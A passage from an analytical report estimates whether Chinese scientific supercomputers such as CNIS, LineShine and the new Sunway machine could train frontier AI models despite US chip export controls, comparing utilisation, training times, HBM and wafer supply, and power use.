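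The total applies only to CNIS. A step on LineShine took about 9 seconds at 1.2 EFLOP/s, or about 10.8 EFLOP, which is 3.6 times as much work as a step on CNIS. This is close to the ratio between the two machines' maximum batch sizes, so the figure of 30 million samples is probably the mistake.

The large model may process even fewer than 4,000 samples per step. At 0.80 million edges per second and 2.66 seconds per step, an eighth of CNIS would process about 280 samples per step, which suggests roughly 2,200 for the whole machine. The same calculation gives about 4,300 for the medium model, so the stated maximum probably refers to that model.

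The choice of batch size changes the cost of one pass through the dataset by more than a factor of ten:

| Samples per step on CNIS | Basis | Time for one pass | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30 million samples in 1,000 steps | 12 hours | 4.7 × 10^22 |
| 4,096 | Stated maximum batch | 3.8 days | 3.4 × 10^23 |
| 2,200 | Edges per second | 7 days | 6.4 × 10^23 |

The two lower batch sizes are more credible. At those sizes, one pass would take 5–10% of the computation used to train Apertus. The lower sizes also weaken the study's claim that the system cuts training from weeks to hours.

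Zhou and colleagues' comparison with UMA has the same problem. They multiply active parameters by samples processed per day and report that CNIS achieved 2,796 times UMA's throughput, which implies about 33,000 samples per step. With 2,200 to 4,096 samples per step, CNIS's throughput would be roughly 190 to 340 times UMA's. CNIS had 176 times as many accelerators as Meta, which used 256 Nvidia H200s. The published figure would therefore make each CNIS accelerator 16 times as fast as an H200, although their FP32 peaks are similar. The lower sample counts would make it one to two times as fast, which is believable.

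Larger batches would shorten a run only if the model still learned well from them. In tests on 1% of the data, raising the batch size from 512 to 4,096 samples increased the final energy loss by less than 10%. The team raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. The tests did not cover the batch of 15,000 samples used on LineShine.

### The model that finished training

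Zhou and colleagues trained only the small version, with 1.09 billion parameters, to completion, citing limited time and computing resources. They used the medium and large versions only for speed tests. They do not report how long the small model's training took or how much computing it used.

They compared it with three other models on 20 measures of error, using each model without further training. It was best or joint best on eight. Against UMA's medium version, the strongest competitor on many tests, it won ten, lost eight and tied two. The table gives a selection, in which lower numbers are better:

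| Test | MatRIS-MoE, small | UMA, medium |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance of materials to compression (GPa) | 7.30 | 14.70 |
| Energies of strained molecules, mean error (kcal/mol) | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Relative energies of forms of ice (kJ/mol) | 2.47 | 6.70 |
| Small-molecule reactions (kcal/mol) | 3.85 | 2.98 |
| Reaction energies on catalysts (eV) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Heat capacity of porous crystals (J/K/g) | 0.15 | 0.04 |

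The small model is therefore competitive with the best available, though not clearly better. It has fewer total parameters than UMA's medium version, which has 1.4 billion, but it uses 190 million for each prediction, nearly four times the roughly 50 million that UMA uses. The accuracy of the 11.5-billion-parameter version, which set the speed records, is unknown.

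## Whether these machines offer a way around AI chip controls

The 2026 machines look fast enough for a Chinese developer to train useful models without American chips. They would do little to help a developer keep up with the leading American ones, because together with the older machines they equal only about 3% of the AI computing capacity China already has, and building many more would take chips and memory that Chinese AI accelerators also need. The older Sunway and Tianhe designs don't use this scarce memory, but they are slower, and nobody appears to have finished training a large language model on them.

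### How the machines compare

The table covers the main Chinese machines, with an Ascend cluster and the Swiss machine Alps for comparison.

| Machine | Chip | 16-bit peak (EFLOP/s) | Measured utilisation in training | Trained to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight | SW26010 | 0.125 (no fast 16-bit arithmetic) | 19%, on one chip | Small translation networks |
| New Sunway | SW26010-Pro | 5.3 | 22% | No large model reported |
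| Tianhe-3 | MT-3000 | 7–9 | None published | No large model reported |
| CNIS, very probably Sugon 8000 | GPU-type accelerator | 21.2 | 35.5% of FP32 peak | MatRIS-MoE, 1.09 billion parameters |
| LineShine | LX2 | 10.9 | 15.7% | See CNIS |
| China Telecom, Shanghai | About 8,000 Ascend chips | At least 2 | 34–36% | TeleChat2, 115 billion parameters |
| Alps, Switzerland | 4,096 Nvidia GPUs | 4.1 | 31% | Apertus, 70 billion parameters |

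Two of the peaks are estimates. The one for Tianhe-3 depends on the chip's clock speed, and the one for China Telecom assumes that its chips are at least as fast as the original Ascend 910. CNIS and LineShine share an entry in the last column because Zhou and colleagues used both machines and do not say which one trained the finished model.

A machine's peak speed is a bad predictor of what developers finished training on it. China Telecom's cluster produced the largest completed model, although its 16-bit peak is the lowest in the table except for TaihuLight's.

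LineShine's 15.7% comes from the satellite-data model mentioned earlier, which *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes. The team ran 20 training steps and averaged the time of the last ten, so the figure leaves out start-up and failures. Each step used 20,480 nodes and processed about 252 million tokens, 15 times the batch in the Swiss team's scaling tests. A language-model developer would probably need a smaller batch. With the Swiss team's batch size, each node would get about 820 tokens per step instead of 12,300, and utilisation would probably fall.

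The team also did some real training at this scale, starting from a pretrained model. The run reached a given loss in 50 steps, while a four-node run had not reached it after more than 5,000. If each node did the same work per step in both runs, the larger run processed about 50 times as much data in its 50 steps as the four-node run did in 5,000, so the comparison is weak evidence that the large batch made learning more efficient. Fifty steps are also only about five minutes of training at the measured speed, leaving out attention.

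Utilisation of 15.7% is low, but not absurdly so. Zhang and colleagues list one other large training run on CPUs, a cosmology model that reached about 2% on 16,384 of Fujitsu's A64FX processors. They also list a 60-billion-parameter language model that reached 23% on 6,144 H100s.

### How long a large run would take

Training time is the training compute divided by the sustained speed. The table shows it for 10^25 FLOP, about 1.5 times the compute used to train Apertus, and for 10^26 FLOP.

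| Machine and assumption | Sustained speed (EFLOP/s) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaihuLight at 19% of peak | 0.024 | 13 years | 130 years |
| China Telecom, 8,000 Ascend chips at 34% | 0.7 | 5.5 months | 4.5 years |
| New Sunway at BaGuaLu's best speed | 1.18 | 98 days | 2.7 years |
| LineShine at the satellite model's speed | 1.54 | 75 days | 2.1 years |
| CNIS at 15% of 16-bit peak | 3.2 | 36 days | 1 year |
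| CNIS at 30% of 16-bit peak | 6.4 | 18 days | 6 months |
| Colossus 1, 200,000 GPUs at Alps's speed per GPU | 61 | 2 days | 19 days |

The CNIS rows use two assumed values because Zhou and colleagues trained in FP32. The higher value, 30%, is about what Alps achieved. It is plausible for CNIS because the accelerators need about 260 FLOP per byte to be fully used, slightly less than an H100, and their software is compatible with AMD's tools for GPUs. China Telecom reached a similar level on Ascend chips, which also lack Nvidia's software. The lower value, 15%, allows for software as immature as LineShine's.

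All these times are optimistic. Apertus took about three months instead of 59 days, and a similar delay would stretch the best case for 10^26 FLOP on CNIS from six months to nine.

If CNIS is Sugon 8000, the machine has since grown from 45,056 accelerators to 100,000. At 30% utilisation, the full machine could do 10^26 FLOP in about 12 weeks. However, the language-model runs that Sugon has described used only about 10,000 accelerators, which would take about 12 weeks to do 10^25 FLOP.

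Colossus 1, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows the scale of American AI clusters. According to Matsuoka, it has more than 200,000 accelerators, draws roughly 300 MW, and is leased entirely to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. If all the accelerators were H100s, their 16-bit peak would be about 200 EFLOP/s, or 18 times LineShine's. Tom's Hardware gives a peak of 497.9 EFLOP/s for Colossus, but that would be about 2.5 PFLOP/s per accelerator, roughly 2.5 times the 16-bit peak of an H100, so the figure probably refers to shorter number formats or includes newer chips.

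Sugon 8000 is one of the largest Chinese clusters with published figures. At 470 TFLOP/s per card, its peak is 47 EFLOP/s, about a quarter of the estimate for Colossus 1. Adding LineShine, the new Sunway machine and Tianhe-3 brings the total to about 72 EFLOP/s. The official figure for China's AI computing capacity in June 2026 was 2,185 EFLOP/s, 30 times as much.

### How much computing recent models needed

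In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had needed less computing than outsiders thought. Kaplan (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that many had needed far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026).

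This makes the training times above look much more threatening to the controls. On the 30% assumption, CNIS could do the arithmetic for most of the year's Claude models in six months or less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) similarly concludes that international agreements to monitor large computers would have to cover far more machines if small clusters can train powerful models. backslashN adds that Anthropic's figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so that stage does not add a large amount of uncounted computation.

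Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He thinks that Anthropic's largest models, including Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and that the statement probably covers several of the smaller Opus models. Both points can be true, so a Chinese centre might have enough computing for a typical 2026 Claude model but too little for the best one.

The disclosure also covers single training runs. A leading developer runs many experiments before each run and needs additional chips to serve the finished model. Anthropic learned to train with so little computing power partly through such experiments, and a developer without its methods would need more than 10^26 operations to get the same result. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

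Efficiency gains also help whoever has the most chips. If a better method halves the compute needed to train a given model, a Chinese centre can train that model in half the time, and the user of Colossus 1 can run twice as many experiments or train something larger. The controls therefore become less effective at keeping a particular capability out of China, but not necessarily less effective at preserving an American lead.

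A useful model needs much less compute. According to Matsuoka, GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model from June 2026, has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion per token. By the 6ND rule, each trillion training tokens takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so 10^25 FLOP would be enough for about 42 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as Apertus was trained on. On paper, LineShine could pretrain a model like this in 75 days, if its software could handle one.

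### What completed runs on other scientific machines show

Aurora, the American scientific supercomputer, is a useful comparison because it has Intel GPUs and so cannot rely on Nvidia's software either. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained two language models there, each on 4 trillion tokens and using 3,072 of the machine's 127,488 GPU tiles. One is a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the other is a mixture of experts with 6.9 billion, of which each token uses 1.3 billion.

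These runs were small. Each took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the compute used to train Apertus. The new Sunway machine could complete one in about seven hours at BaGuaLu's best speed. The team stopped training its larger models, which had up to 220 billion parameters, after 100 billion tokens because it only wanted to show that the software could handle them.

The Aurora team, by contrast, finished its small models and tested them. At 6.3 million tokens per batch, each run took about 635,000 steps, compared with 500 for BaGuaLu's longest published run. Vooturi and colleagues compared their mixture-of-experts model with OLMoE, an open model of the same design trained on the same data. Their model averaged 67.0 on nine benchmarks, against 68.5 for OLMoE, which was trained on 1.3 passes through the data. The two models' scores also followed similar paths during training,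 which is good evidence that the software was working correctly on the unfamiliar chips.

Nobody appears to have published such a test for a language model on LineShine, CNIS or the new Sunway machine. It would take little computing time, since LineShine could repeat either Aurora run in about six hours at the satellite model's speed. The speed records alone don't show whether a language model would train correctly for hundreds of thousands of steps.

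The United States has several scientific supercomputers, including Aurora, with better chips than the Chinese machines, yet American companies train their leading models elsewhere. They do so not because of export controls, but because scientific centres have other work to do and AI companies want machines they can use all year. The same reasons may also help explain the lack of famous models from Chinese supercomputers.

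One training run on the French supercomputer Jean Zay suggests how much time a shared centre might spare. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Lucie, a French model with 7 billion parameters, took 574,564 GPU-hours over about three months. That was roughly 5% of the yearly GPU-hour budget of the machine's H100 section.

In 5% of a year, or 18 days, LineShine could do about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the compute used to train Apertus. CNIS could do 10^25 FLOP in the same time at 30% utilisation. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take CNIS half a year, even if nothing went wrong.

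Lucie also shows the risk of relying on measured peak speeds. The model processed about 2.3 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND rule implies an average of 47 TFLOP/s per GPU, under 5% of an H100's peak. The GPU-hours used to calculate that average may include tests or failed runs, but a Chinese centre would have those too.

### The argument that China has found another route

Several commentators treated LineShine as a defeat for the controls. Peddie, an industry analyst, wrote that it proved the controls had not stopped China's ambitions in high-performance computing. Popa called it a direct answer to them. The commentators are right about scientific computing, because China has built the fastest machine in the Linpack ranking without American processors. But Peddie's claim is about supercomputing in general, and LineShine's advantage is in FP64.

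Matsuoka makes a more careful case, which extends to AI, that LineShine's rate of improvement matters more than its present lag. A comparison with Fugaku, the Japanese machine whose CPUs inspired this kind of design, gives his argument some support. Fugaku has a 16-bit peak of 2.1 EFLOP/s from 158,976 processors, according to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*. An LX2's 16-bit peak is therefore about 18 times that of one Fugaku processor.

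He also argues that American companies depend on investors, who may pull back if demand for AI disappoints, while the Chinese state can keep building through a downturn. He cites Huawei as a precedent, since it combined patient state-backed capital with open standards and low prices to win telecoms markets around the world. LineShine uses standard Arm instructions and open software such as PyTorch, so he sees no software barrier like Nvidia's CUDA to keep customers away.

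The experience of programmers on LineShine weakens that last point, because although an open standard lets software run on a new chip, programmers still have to make it fast. PyTorch ran on the machine, but slowly. Starting from the manufacturer's mathematical library, Zhang and colleagues cut the time for a training step on one node from 51.3 seconds to 5.0. They wrote new matrix routines, decided separately for each kind of operation which data to put in HBM, and reorganised how PyTorch issues its work, which had been taking up 24% of the time.

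The financial argument may apply better to China as a whole than to this machine, since LineShine reportedly had no government funding.

World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race* reports another argument, from unnamed US analysts, that using standard CPUs exposes a loophole in the American rules. It is hard to see what the loophole would be, because the limits on chips depend on speed, whatever the maker calls the chip. If the LX2 reaches its listed INT8 speed, its total processing performance is 960 × 8 = 7,680, well over the limit of 4,800, so an American company could not freely sell China an equivalent CPU. LineShine can use the LX2 despite the limit because the chip is Chinese.

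### Chinese wafers and high-bandwidth memory

Building one machine is much easier than building dozens. LineShine's Linpack run used 45,360 processors, each with two compute dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the cores. The size of the dies is unknown, but if each measured 800 square millimetres, near the practical maximum, a standard 300-millimetre wafer would hold about 64. If half of them worked, the machine would have needed about 2,800 wafers. That is a modest order for a large chip factory, which can process tens of thousands of wafers a month.

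Matching Colossus 1, however, would take 39 LineShines at the speeds in the training-time table, with a total of 1.6 million processors and nearly 13 million stacks of HBM. On the same assumptions about the dies, that means about 100,000 wafers.

Those wafers would have to come from the most advanced Chinese factories, which also make Huawei's Ascend chips. Morgan expects China's domestic supercomputer designs to depend on SMIC. He describes the earlier exascale machines as hot, bulky and presumably expensive because of their older manufacturing processes. He thinks the state will pay anyway, because it wants to design aircraft and nuclear weapons without waiting for US approval. This is a good reason to expect more machines like LineShine, but not as many as AI developers would want.

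Memory may be the tighter limit. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) identified HBM as the bottleneck for Ascend production. Each LineShine node has 64 GB of HBM, as much as one of the newer Ascend cards or one CNIS accelerator. The HBM in LineShine's 22,680 nodes could therefore have equipped about as many of those Ascend cards, if the memory types were interchangeable.

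Ascend cards would probably have been better for training than LineShine nodes. Each LineShine node sustained about 75 TFLOP/s on the satellite model. At China Telecom's utilisation, an Ascend chip sustains at least 87 TFLOP/s, and more if it is faster than the original 910. Ascend chips can therefore train models at least as fast with the same amount of HBM, and they need fewer compute dies than LineShine, which uses four per 64 GB.

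If LineShine's memory really is Chinese, Matsuoka is right that it avoids the high prices caused by the worldwide shortage, but China may still not make enough HBM.

There is little firm public information on how much China can make, and Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker CXMT do not appear to publish their output of AI chips, advanced wafers or HBM. Official capacity figures suggest a rough ceiling. China's AI computing capacity grew by about 1,400 EFLOP/s in the year to June 2026. If all of that had come from new Chinese chips as fast as those in CNIS, it would amount to about 3 million accelerators with 64 GB of HBM each, or about 190 petabytes of HBM. Actual domestic output was probably well below this, because the official figures include imported chips.

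Analysts who support the controls emphasise these limits. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the chip plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. It estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and projected that the gap would reach 17 times in 2027. It also reported that Huawei's next chip, due in 2026, was weaker than its existing one, and suggested that manufacturing problems might be the reason.

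The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, accepts in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek partly reflects failures in the early controls. It argues that the controls can still work if the US government prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from producing a viable AI chip. By that test, LineShine and Sugon 8000 matter mainly as evidence of what Chinese factories can make. If SMIC could make enough chips for dozens of LineShines, it could make Ascend chips for Huawei instead, and AI developers would have little use for the supercomputers.

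The older machines' chips, Sunway's SW26010-Pro and Tianhe's MT-3000, use ordinary DRAM rather than HBM, and the Sunway chip can be made on an older production line. In principle, China could therefore build large numbers of these chips without reducing Huawei's HBM supply. But a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need about 940,000 Sunway chips at BaGuaLu's best speed, nearly ten times as many as BaGuaLu used. Communication between supernodes already slowed that system, and a batch large enough to keep ten times as many nodes busy would be far too large for efficient learning.

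### Electricity and other users

LineShine performs 52 billion operations per second per watt on Linpack, according to Matsuoka, so it draws about 42 MW. The 20,480 nodes in the satellite test would draw about 38 MW. A 75-day run of 10^25 FLOP on those nodes would use 69 GWh. That electricity would cost about $5.5 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the American price Matsuoka uses in his estimates.

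No government would abandon an important model over that bill. Power matters more if a country tries to build many such machines. LineShine uses about five times as much electricity as Colossus 1 per unit of training speed, so 39 LineShines would draw about 1.5 GW to do the work of a 300 MW cluster. The comparison is rough because training may draw less power than Linpack and the figure for LineShine may leave out cooling.

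Access is a bigger problem for a single training run. Scientists have already used LineShine for a brain simulation with 100 trillion synapses (Feng and colleagues) and for the quantum calculations on 100 million atoms (Xu and colleagues), both of which suit the machine's design. Training a language model would displace such work for months and be less efficient than on an AI cluster. The government could order a centre to make room, as it might for a military model, but a company would have little reason to ask.

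Chinese companies have better options than these supercomputers. They can train on Ascend clusters, as China Telecom did, or on the American chips they already own. Some can also buy Nvidia's H200, mostly for use abroad, under licences that reportedly cover up to 100,000 chips each. About 5,000 H200s, a twentieth of that limit, would match LineShine's best training result and be more useful to a developer than the whole machine.

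### Useful models and the frontier

Matsuoka estimates that a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026 and expects this to rise to $18–38 billion by 2030. Over the same period, he expects the cost of roughly matching the previous generation, by further training an open model, to fall from about $40 million towards $5 million. These figures are scenario assumptions more than measurements, but the two costs are plausibly moving in opposite directions.

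Scientific supercomputers are well suited to AI work that needs less computing power. A national centre could use a small share of its annual computing time to adapt an open model to Chinese law, medicine or materials science, or to train a specialised model from scratch. It could do the same for a weapons laboratory that wants to keep everything on domestic hardware. Chip controls cannot prevent this on machines that already exist, and they would be a poor way to try.

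Matching frontier developers with these machines would be much harder, even if 10^26 operations are enough to train many leading models, because those developers train several large models a year, run experiments continuously and serve millions of users. Sugon 8000 is the only machine in this comparison that comes close to the necessary scale. It is also the most like an ordinary AI cluster, with GPU-type accelerators, HBM and familiar software, so its success would have little to do with the Sunway and Tianhe tradition. If Chinese developers do catch up without American chips, they will probably use many more accelerators like Sugon 8000's, or Ascend chips.
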